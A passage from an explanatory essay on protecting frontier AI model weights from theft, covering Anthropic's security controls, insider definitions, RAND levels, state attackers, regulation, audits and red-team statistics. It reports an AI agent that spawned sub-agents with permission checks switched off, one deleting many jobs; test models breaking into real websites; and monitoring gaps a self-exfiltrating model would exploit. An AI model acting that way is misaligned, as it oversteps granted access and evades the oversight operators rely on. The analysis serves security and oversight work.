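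| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Searches combined logs for unusual patterns |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

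Five of these ten controls mainly hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials or infected a laptop. Two-party approval does the most to stop insiders. None of the ten would do much against someone with tools inside a data centre, although Anthropic includes physical attacks among the six kinds of threat it plans for. The list covers only notable controls, so there may be others that protect against physical attacks.

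The list also contains few numbers, and omits the egress limit and the number of people who can copy the weights. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors use these standards to check whether a company has sensible security processes and follows them, but such checks do not show whether it could keep out a particular attacker.

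Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls, according to the security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This time Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but it redacted the caveats and didn't say which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one control, two-party approval. Anthropic may have found new weaknesses since then, or it may have described old ones more fully in the private version. The redactions are reasonable because publishing the caveats would help thieves, but they leave the public unable to tell which controls have known gaps.

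Faisal reports that in August Anthropic called its own security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and added that no other leading developer meets the bar either. The report covers events only up to 15 July, as Zvi notes, so its account was more than four months old when the Financial Times published its story.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic added sophisticated insiders to the list of excluded attackers on 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Critics have since argued that the company was not meeting its commitment even with this exclusion.

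Their argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect its weights against corporate spies. Anthropic runs its models on machines owned by other companies, including Google, which builds rival models. Whoever hosts a machine can probably get at the weights on it, since even confidential computing requires trust in the host. A cloud company could therefore probably steal the weights, which is the kind of theft Anthropic promised to prevent.

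This conclusion follows only if the staff of cloud companies count as outsiders. Defenders of Anthropic read "sophisticated insider" as anyone with access to systems that process the weights, whoever employs them. On this reading, ASL-3 does not cover the cloud companies' administrators or the executives who can give them orders, and Anthropic has not broken its promise. The definition in the February report supports this reading, because it refers to access and does not mention an employer.

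Critics reply that an insider normally means an employee. Anthropic's own policy supported this reading, since it covered employees and the insider risk programme under one heading and vendors under supply chain. A Google administrator who copies Claude's weights for Google would then be a corporate spy rather than an insider. Critics add that if the broader definition makes the head of a rival AI laboratory an insider because his company owns the servers, it is unclear whether Anthropic would even treat his downloading the weights to study them as a security incident.

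A good answer to that last point is that permission to run a model does not include permission to copy it or to handle the weights without extensive logging. The download would therefore still be a breach, but one that Anthropic has not promised to prevent. The group of people left out is still just as large. One critic put it at hundreds who have both a motive and an opportunity to take the weights, including many who do not work for Anthropic, and thought that nobody would guess this from reading the policy.

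Both readings of the footnote are defensible. The broader reading fits its wording better, but makes the promise about corporate spies much weaker than it sounds, because it exempts the companies best placed to spy. Under the narrower reading, Anthropic has probably not met its commitment, although no one has shown publicly what a cloud company's staff could access.

The commitment has also become softer. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains these promises, Anthropic (2026) stopped treating ASL-3 as a fixed list of required controls. The February risk report calls the old lists "overly rigid" and describes what the safeguards "aim to be". This makes a violation harder to prove than it was when specific controls were required.

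### Recent break-ins and near misses

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. SL3 should withstand a team more than three times that size, so the break-in suggests that OpenAI may fall short of it, although breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give access to its weights.

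According to the blogger's account of the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, much as it had needed an outside tip to learn of the contractors' access in April. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

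New controls would very likely prevent a repeat, but Anthropic's automated monitoring of AI use still does not cover all employees or everything that happens on sensitive clusters. Some internal traffic gets only light checks. One monitor samples 0.2 percent of the general traffic in which models use tools. A thief, or a model trying to copy itself out, would look for these gaps. Because Anthropic also has separate security monitoring, the gaps don't show that someone could move terabytes of weights unnoticed, but they make it harder to assume that the control called "central monitoring" is as complete as its name suggests.

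Zvi gives another example of slow detection. During Anthropic's tests, models that had open internet access by mistake broke into real websites three times. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to improve their security. OpenAI tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff in 2025, according to *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own. By November 2026, both companies were hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The new staff know how states operate, but they can't quickly change the buildings and chips that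 the higher security levels depend on.

### What the companies promise

Other developers have also made promises about weight security, in frameworks that are hard to compare. These are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so the table shows what each had promised as of those dates. The row for Anthropic reflects its 2026 documents.

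| Company | Target level | Attacker covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, its own standard | Most non-state attackers, and insiders without access to systems that process the weights | A trust can request an external review of risk reports |
| OpenAI | "High", its own standard | No fixed class of attacker | Regular security audits by third parties |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; SL4 for models that can automate it | The attacker class that RAND matches with each level | None specified for weight security |
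| Meta | None | Hacking and exfiltration in general | None specified for weight security |
| xAI | None | Motivated non-state attackers | None specified for weight security |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that uses RAND's levels, which makes its promise the easiest to test. But SL2, its target for models that help with weapons, does not cover insiders. Google DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. Meta promises to prevent the theft of its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

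Outside checks are the weakest part of the table. OpenAI's framework provides for audits but does not tie them to a class of attacker, so a successful audit would not show which attackers the company can keep out. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to select reviewers and what access they get. But the trust did not request a review of the August report, and Zvi thinks it should request one next time.

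### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the infrastructure they run on. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

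Under the code, each company sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The code also lists measures for unreleased weights, including a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption in storage and in transit, background checks on people with access, and confidential computing where appropriate.

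The code does not require SL3 or any other RAND level, and it doesn't define how capable an insider companies must protect against. Anthropic could argue that it meets the duty by protecting against unsophisticated insiders. A regulator could reply that insiders with access matter most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering by people inside and outside the company. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but a developer that openly describes weak security complies with the disclosure requirement. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy.

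SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. So the law does little to help outsiders judge whether the absence of known thefts means that none have happened. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would close this reporting gap for thefts that companies detect.

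### The same controls, different ratings

People can agree on how well every control works and still disagree about whether the protection is good enough, because they have different attackers in mind. The invented figures from the earlier hazard estimate show how much this can matter. In that example the annual chance of theft was 1 percent for criminals, 1.5 percent for insiders and 18 percent for states. Suppose the figure for insiders consists of 0.3 percent for staff without access to the weights and 1.2 percent for staff with access, and add 1 percent for people at cloud companies. If the risks are independent, the totals are:

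| Attackers counted | Hazard per year | Below a limit of 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and staff without access | 1.3% | Yes |
| The same, plus people at cloud companies | 2.3% | No |
| The same, plus staff with access | 3.5% | No |
| The same, plus states | 21% | No |

The first row corresponds to ASL-3 as Anthropic's defenders read it, and the second to ASL-3 as the critics read it. The third is closest to SL3. The locks, logs and egress limit are the same in all three rows, but the protection is adequate only in the first.

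More information about the controls would not settle this kind of disagreement. The members of a consortium have to agree on the list of attackers before anyone starts grading, and the list should identify people by employer and access, because a word like "insider" is too vague. One sentence in Anthropic's policy about the employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have settled most of the argument over what the company had promised.

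## Whether a determined state can be kept out

In the last example, adding states to the list of attackers raised the hazard from 3.5 to 21 percent a year. Experts disagree about how much any defence could lower that hazard. Some of the experts who advised RAND in 2024 thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state (OC5).

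### Why pessimists expect a state to succeed

Organisations that invested heavily in security have still lost secrets. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes how China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. The hackers broke into less secure companies on the project, then used that access to reach others. AI developers also rely on many suppliers.

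Ladish thinks leading states can compromise almost any target, but at a high price. Finding a new zero-day can cost millions of dollars, and using it may reveal the flaw to the software maker, who then fixes it. States therefore choose their targets carefully, and the world's best AI model would be an obvious one. RAND also points out that one more operation costs a state much less than the price of its tools suggests, because the state uses the same tools many times.

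In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that attackers have hacked phones knowing only the number, broken into an isolated nuclear weapons programme, and found dozens of zero-days a year that went undetected for seven years on average. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that even after an all-out private security effort, China would probably still get the weights if stealing them was its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

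The pessimists also stress that a developer cannot lock the weights away, because they are in use. Technicians repair the servers and engineers update the software, and each change may give an attacker an opening. The defender has to stop every attempt for years, because a single successful one is enough to steal the weights.

### Why optimists think weights are a good thing to protect

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees that security is hard and that companies cannot afford to protect everything against states. But in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that companies should concentrate on protecting the weights. Customers and most researchers need a model's answers, not its weights. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few places and limit what kinds of data go in and out, and how fast.

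The size of the weights also makes them easier to protect, since nobody can memorise terabytes, as IAPS points out. A developer can gather its weights on secured servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impossible to do the same with know-how.

Brundage gives two examples of successful protection. Governments have kept nuclear weapons ready for use without letting terrorists get them. Companies protect the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital signatures tell browsers which websites to trust. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people depend on them every day. Brundage notes that most successful attacks exploit software or trick people, and few involve breaking into a deep vault. He wants better hardware and software to make stealing weights more like breaking into one.

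Neither root keys nor warheads compare very well with model weights. A root key is short and its owner can keep it offline most of the time, whereas thousands of chips use the weights all day. A stolen warhead is missing from the store, but weights can be copied without removing the original. The F-35 theft may be a closer match, because the thieves took files and not aircraft. But those files were spread across many companies, and a developer can keep its weights in far fewer places.

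### What RAND thinks SL5 would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But RAND did not consider SL5 impossible in principle. It left out measures that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the remaining work was mostly development.

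The largest unsolved problem was how to serve a model to customers while meeting SL5. RAND recommended developing a sealed device that would use a model's weights without revealing them, much as a hardware security module does with a secret key.

Aschenbrenner argues that a government would have to help because it can vet staff more thoroughly than a company can, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on its agencies' knowledge of how states attack. He admits that governments' security record is far from perfect. A consortium of states would also have to trust the host government, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect from intelligence services that use state power in their own country.

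By August 2026 RAND was more hopeful about part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for sites that protect models from advanced states and "can be built today with proven technologies". The sites would keep the parts of the system strictly separate and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that components behave as intended. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response.

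The 2026 strategy does not contradict the 2024 judgement, because it covers purpose-built sites that run finished models, and training a leading model under such protection is a different problem. Also, no one can find out whether a design resists attack until a working site has been built.

### Models that serve the public

Many people had understood Anthropic's earlier policy as a promise to protect its most capable future models from state hackers, or else stop building them. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic wrote that the strongest safeguards might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's judgement on SL5. A staff member who led the revision wrote in a personal post that models needing such protection could well arrive within two years. The staff member saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development,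 perhaps for years, or offering the models only in very limited settings.

Some outside critics had told Anthropic's staff for years that the old goal was unachievable. In the debate that followed the revision, one reader objected that Claude already handled classified information for the US government, so some copies must be well protected. A critic replied that those copies probably were reasonably secure, but that the same weights were also stored in many data centres connected to the internet. To remove the weights from those data centres, Anthropic would have to shut down its consumer product and lose, by this critic's estimate, 99 percent of its income.

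This argument is strong because a thief can pick the easiest copy to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from an isolated site and a 2 percent chance at each of 20 public sites. If these risks are independent, the state's chance of stealing the weights from at least one site in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98^20, or about 34 percent. Making the isolated site perfectly secure would lower that only to about 33 percent.

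A developer can avoid this problem by using a model only internally. The critics thought that even then, building secure enough sites would halt the company's most advanced training for months, if not years. RAND's newer design might shorten the wait for a developer that only wants to run a finished model in isolation.

### An 80 to 90 percent chance over two years

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defines "state-proof" security as enough to give even a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He considers this roughly equivalent to SL5, and thinks developers will need it once AI makes AI research about ten times faster. They might need something stronger soon afterwards, because a state might make an unprecedented effort.

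Greenblatt's standard is more precise than RAND's definition, under which one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops "most" such operations. Greenblatt's standard still allows considerable risk. If the risk is the same each year, a 90 percent chance of keeping the weights for two years means a yearly chance of theft of 1 − √0.9, or about 5 percent, and an 80 percent chance means almost 11 percent. If three members of a consortium each hold a comparable model and each face one such effort, and the efforts are independent, the chance that all three keep their weights is 51 to 73 percent.

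A critic with a background in formal security replied that nobody would get even 80 percent protection for two years. Greenblatt and the critic had partly misunderstood each other. The critic took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals, alongside its own survival, while Greenblatt meant one of the three cyber operations it cares about most in a given year. The critic accepted that this was a slightly weaker threat, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use against it for two years.

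The critic also argued that RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept its rules on isolation and suppliers. In the critic's experience, when organisations learn what they would have to do to get the assurance they want, they often refuse, then put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. The critic would rather prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, since they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

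The critic doubts that a real SL5 site would keep a determined state out, and also doubts that anyone will build one. The doubt about whether one will be built draws on direct experience, and the draft SL5 Standard allows the behaviour the critic describes, because it lets a company certify its own building. The doubt about whether a site would keep a state out is a matter of judgement, as is Greenblatt's figure of 80 to 90 percent. States run only a handful of such operations and keep most of them secret, so nobody can count how often they fail.

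### For how long, and at what cost to the attacker

Several of these positions are compatible, because they concern different attackers, periods and settings:

| Position | Attacker | Period | Setting | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Determined and capable state | None given | System connected to the internet, standard products | Not feasible |
| RAND, 2026 | Advanced states | None given | Purpose-built site that runs models | Can be built today |
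| Aschenbrenner's expert | China, as its top priority | None given | All-out private effort | Theft still likely |
| The same expert | China, as its top priority | None given | Something close to a government project | Chance of theft in single digits |
| Greenblatt | One of China's top three cyber operations | Two years | Roughly SL5 | 80 to 90 percent chance that the theft fails, as a goal |
| Greenblatt's critic | One of China's top three cyber operations | Two years | Any file in use | Goal not achievable |

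Whether a state can be kept out depends heavily on how long the weights must be protected, but only Greenblatt and his critic name a period. If openly available models will catch up in nine months, the developer has to protect the weights only until then. At the rate of theft implied by Greenblatt's figures, the chance of getting through nine months without a theft is 92 to 96 percent. The chance could be higher, because a top-priority operation may take years to prepare. But according to RAND, intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a state may already be inside an old network when the developer puts a new model on it.

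Brundage aims to make theft far more expensive than training an equivalent model. He notes that Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about $1 billion. If each attempted theft costs that much and 15 percent succeed, a state will spend an average of $6.7 billion per success. A state that can train a similar model for less has little reason to steal one. The expense does not deter a state that cannot buy enough chips at any price, and a state that already has the tools will pay much less than $1 billion per attempt.

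Protection is useful even if one leading state can defeat it. That state would not want terrorists to have the model either, so it would probably guard the copy it stole. With weaker protection, many more groups could steal the weights, including some that would publish them.

### What has happened to classified networks

Government networks for classified material are the closest existing comparison to an SL5 site. In late 2014, hackers got into the US State Department's unclassified email and appear to have used this access to reach the White House's computers. Fortune (2015) reported that they seemed to have entered only the unclassified network, which the White House keeps separate from the classified one. The separation apparently worked, although the public evidence for this comes from the government that was hacked.

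Chinese hackers also stole 22 million records about people with US security clearances. They did not reach the CIA's records, which were in a separate database. But according to Ladish, China could still identify CIA officers who were posing as diplomats, because their names were missing from the stolen files. Weights are safer in this respect, since nobody can reconstruct a model from what is missing in other files.

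Stuxnet is better evidence that a state can get into a heavily guarded site. But the attackers only had to get a program in, whereas someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out. An SL5 site may therefore resist theft better than sabotage. Training requires large amounts of outside data, so a state that cannot copy a model might corrupt the data to change how the model behaves.

At a hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of new AI models before release.

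No government agency has publicly confirmed this, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, and nobody has disclosed which systems were affected or how badly. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes the break-in as part of a controlled exercise. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in the Economist, later said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very specific conditions.

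If the testers started inside the networks, the exercise didn't test whether an outsider could get in. Breaking into a system is also easier than removing terabytes of weights from it unnoticed. But if Warner's account is roughly right, SL5's requirement that weights be protected as well as Top Secret material is less reassuring than it sounds. The exercise would also have shown the NSA which flaws to fix before a hostile state found them.

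### Would strong security slow safety research?

Strict security slows all research, and may slow safety research most. One safety researcher argues that the most promising work for the near future, such as monitoring models and containing those that might misbehave, requires wide access to the most capable models. Under strict security, researchers have to wait for approvals and can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Those who study a model's inner workings may be unable to export their data, because it could reveal too much about the weights. The researcher still considers these drawbacks small enough for a developer of dangerous technology to accept.

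Some of the burden is avoidable. RAND suggests giving staff restricted interfaces that let them use and study a model but not copy it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting weights disrupts daily work less than protecting know-how, because protecting know-how requires limits on what people say and write. The SL5 Task Force and Nevo's essay for IFP propose preparing for SL5 now and switching to it only when a model needs it. This would postpone much of the burden but not remove it.

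Aschenbrenner replies that if every American laboratory worked 10 percent more slowly because of security, the country would still keep 90 percent of its progress as an advantage over its rivals, but it would keep none if they stole everything. He also expects gradual security improvements to be less disruptive than emergency measures.

This answers the worry about falling behind, but not the worry that safety research will fall behind other AI research. A consortium that controls the pace of development can deal with that by waiting longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict security slows safety research by 30 percent, so that 12 months of work takes 17. At the hazard implied by Greenblatt's figures, the chance of losing the weights in those 17 months is 7 to 15 percent. With weaker security and a hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance is 20 percent over the original 12 months,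 so the slower programme is safer. But if strict security lowered the hazard only to 15 percent a year, the chance over 17 months would be about 21 percent, and the extra protection would not have reduced the risk.

Security staff also have limited time. The Anthropic employee who led the policy revision worried that the focus on weights, and on egress limits in particular, had made the company neglect less glamorous improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Protecting weights may not be the best use of a security team's next hour, particularly if the team has little hope of stopping a state.

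### Would it make winning a race more valuable?

If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning a race to build advanced AI brings only a short advantage, and losing does little lasting harm. Better security could therefore give states a stronger reason to race. Let D be the advantage of having the leading model over not having it, and q the chance that the loser steals the model. If a theft wipes out the advantage, winning is worth (1 − q) × D more than losing. If better security cuts q from 70 to 15 percent, this difference nearly triples, from 0.3 × D to 0.85 × D.

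Aschenbrenner replies that theft would make the race more dangerous. It could cut a lead of one or two years to one or two months, removing the time that the longer lead leaves for making advanced AI safe. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. They may skip the precautions its developer had planned, or make it more capable as fast as they can.

The two effects could occur at different times. Before the model is built, states may hurry because they expect to be able to keep it secure. Once it is built, security lets its developer slow down without losing the lead to a thief. A consortium can weaken the incentive to race by sharing the benefits of the leading model, so that coming second is less of a loss. If sharing halves D, the same improvement in security raises the advantage of winning from 0.15 to about 0.43 of the original D, instead of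 0.85.

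## Testing whether the protection works

One successful theft would prove that a site cannot keep a state out, but years without a theft would not prove that it can, because the state may not have tried yet or may have succeeded unnoticed. *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), explains how this asymmetry affects the advice that security specialists give.

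If someone claims that eight independent layers are enough to stop a certain attacker, an attacker of that kind who gets through all eight refutes the claim. Refuting the claim that a site needs eight layers would require pointing to a secure site with only seven, and nobody can observe that a site is secure. The weaker claim that a measure improves security is also hard to refute. If sites with and without the measure do equally well, its supporters can reply that it is a backup for a main defence that has not failed yet, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures.

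Lists of security measures tend to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Nor can anyone rank the measures by importance. This matters for SL5, which takes up researchers' time as well as costing money. If the members of a consortium treat every measure as indispensable, they will never find out which ones they don't need.

Herley's remedy is to state under what conditions, and within what period, a measure should make a visible difference. The prediction that someone will steal the weights can be proved wrong only if it includes a deadline, such as 18 months. Vague conditions also make a claim impossible to disprove, because if it applies only to "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Mathematical proofs have the same problem, since they start from assumptions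 about what attackers can do.

Herley accepts the objection that nobody serious thinks of security as all or nothing, and that attackers have limited money and knowledge. He considers probability estimates very useful when they reflect such limits. How much weight falsifiability should carry is also debatable. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little agreement on what "scientific" means in security research.

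The difficulty is worse for model weights than Herley suggests, because he assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. A theft of weights can go unnoticed, so a failed defence may look like a successful one. A claim that the annual risk of theft is below 2 percent can be tested only to the extent that somebody would notice a theft.

### Checklists, certificates and design reviews

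A checklist shows that a company says it has a control, and a certificate shows that an assessor found the paperwork and procedures in order, but neither shows that the control would stop a theft. According to *AI Security Priorities*, organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with the many existing standards, including RAND's security levels. Companies can also tailor their controls to what the assessor measures. For example, a company can pass a check that two people must approve every copy of the weights, even if the second person approves every request within seconds.

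Some promises are too vague to assess even with a checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0 percent for measurable containment thresholds. The developer promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors but gave no number that an assessor could check.

In a design review, specialists study the plans and look for a route to the weights that no defence blocks. They can do this before anyone starts building or orders chips, so a review is especially useful for the parts of SL5 that take a long time to put in place. The review can include a formal proof, for example that a network device cannot send out more than a set amount of data.

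A review can miss differences between the plans and the finished site, and it covers only the attacks that the designers considered. For example, a reviewer who accepted Intel's and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks could have approved a design that researchers later defeated with cheap equipment. A company can also take advantage of a review's limited scope by submitting its strongest part and leaving out the backup store.

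### Audits with inside access

An auditor with inside access can compare the plans with the running systems, count the people who can copy the weights, and ask staff what they do when the approval system is down. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose grading such audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of limited access to permanent verification:

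| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of how the models work, unredacted safety arguments, incident records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
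| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know |

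The cost figures are rough estimates. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

These levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the strength of the protection. An AAL-3 audit could establish very reliably that a company is only at SL2, so a consortium needs to ask for both grades. An AAL-2 audit might be enough among partners who trust one another, since it can uncover negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases where nobody can assume that, such as an agreement between the United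 States and China.

Auditors can also be right about the systems they examined but miss weaknesses elsewhere in the company. Excellent security in a customer-facing service is little evidence that the storage holding the weights is secure, and strong protection for a flagship model is little evidence that an experimental version or a copy in a customer's data centre is well guarded. Even if auditors examine the right system, it may change the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

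Companies can game an audit by choosing its scope, its timing and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, which gave the firm good reason not to upset its client. Self-certification is riskier still. Boeing itself came to certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who represented the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

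### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside reviews of leading AI companies in January 2026, reviewers had seen much less than AAL-2 requires. Most could only send questions to a model and study its answers, often for no more than a few weeks before its release. The deeper pilots also gave reviewers some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. They rarely if ever saw training data or the inside of a model. Most of this work examined what models can do and how they behave, not whether someone could steal them.

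Anthropic (2025) gave reviewers more information in a pilot for its report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. It showed METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, all the redacted passages and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers still could not see those passages, but someone outside the company had checked that they were not hidden just because they were embarrassing. The same arrangement would suit a report on weight security.

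Technology may eventually reduce the need to choose between giving evaluators access and protecting secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator run tests inside protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trials used only small systems that were not in production.

### What failed attacks prove

A red team tries to steal the weights, or a harmless file that stands in for them. The developer learns of at least one route that works if the team succeeds, but learns much less if it fails.

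Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. At 95 percent confidence, the highest success rate that such a result leaves open is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent attacks, all unsuccessful | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
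| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If real attackers of the same strength tried four times a year, their chance of getting the weights within the year could then be as high as 1 − 0.74^4, or about 70 percent. To support a claim that this chance is at most 2 percent, a developer would need almost 600 failed test attacks and no successes. If each attack cost the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, the tests could cost nearly $6 billion.

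The attacks also have to be independent. Ten attempts by one team with the same tools tend to miss the same weaknesses, so they may provide little more evidence than one attempt. If all ten went through the network, they didn't test resistance to bribery. The bound also applies only to attackers as strong as the testers. *AI Security Priorities* says that developers can generally hire teams that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and could profit from the paper's recommendations, although admitting the tests' limits does little to promote them. They disclosed this connection, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

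Testers who are weaker than real attackers can partly make up for it by starting with some access already granted. If a red team cannot afford a zero-day, it can be given the access that the zero-day would have provided. *AI Security Priorities* recommends this for OC5 tests, and also recommends giving testers employees' credentials, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system.

Testing in stages also gives a tighter bound on the chance of theft from the same number of attacks. Suppose ten attacks fail to get from the office network to the weights, and ten more that start at the weights fail to get them out of the building. With at least 90 percent confidence, the success rates of both stages are then at most 26 percent, so a complete theft succeeds at most 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7 percent, of the time. Twenty failed attempts at the complete theft would give a bound of 11 percent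 at the same confidence. But the staged result holds only if the testers in the second stage start with everything a real thief would have by then.

Companies can make a red team fail by giving it too little time, forbidding its best methods or warning the staff. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends that specifications state how many person-years of expert work a test requires, and allow the red team to deceive staff, use malicious software and try to enter the building. The specifications should also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws, and require a retest. After a major repair, the developer has to restart its count of failed attacks, because the earlier ones tested a different system.

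### Continuous measurement

Systems keep changing after red teams and auditors leave, and continuous measurement shows whether the controls still work. A developer can record how much data leaves the building, how many people can copy the weights and how quickly staff investigate alarms. *AI Security Priorities* suggests borrowing from nuclear regulation, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at every US reactor site.

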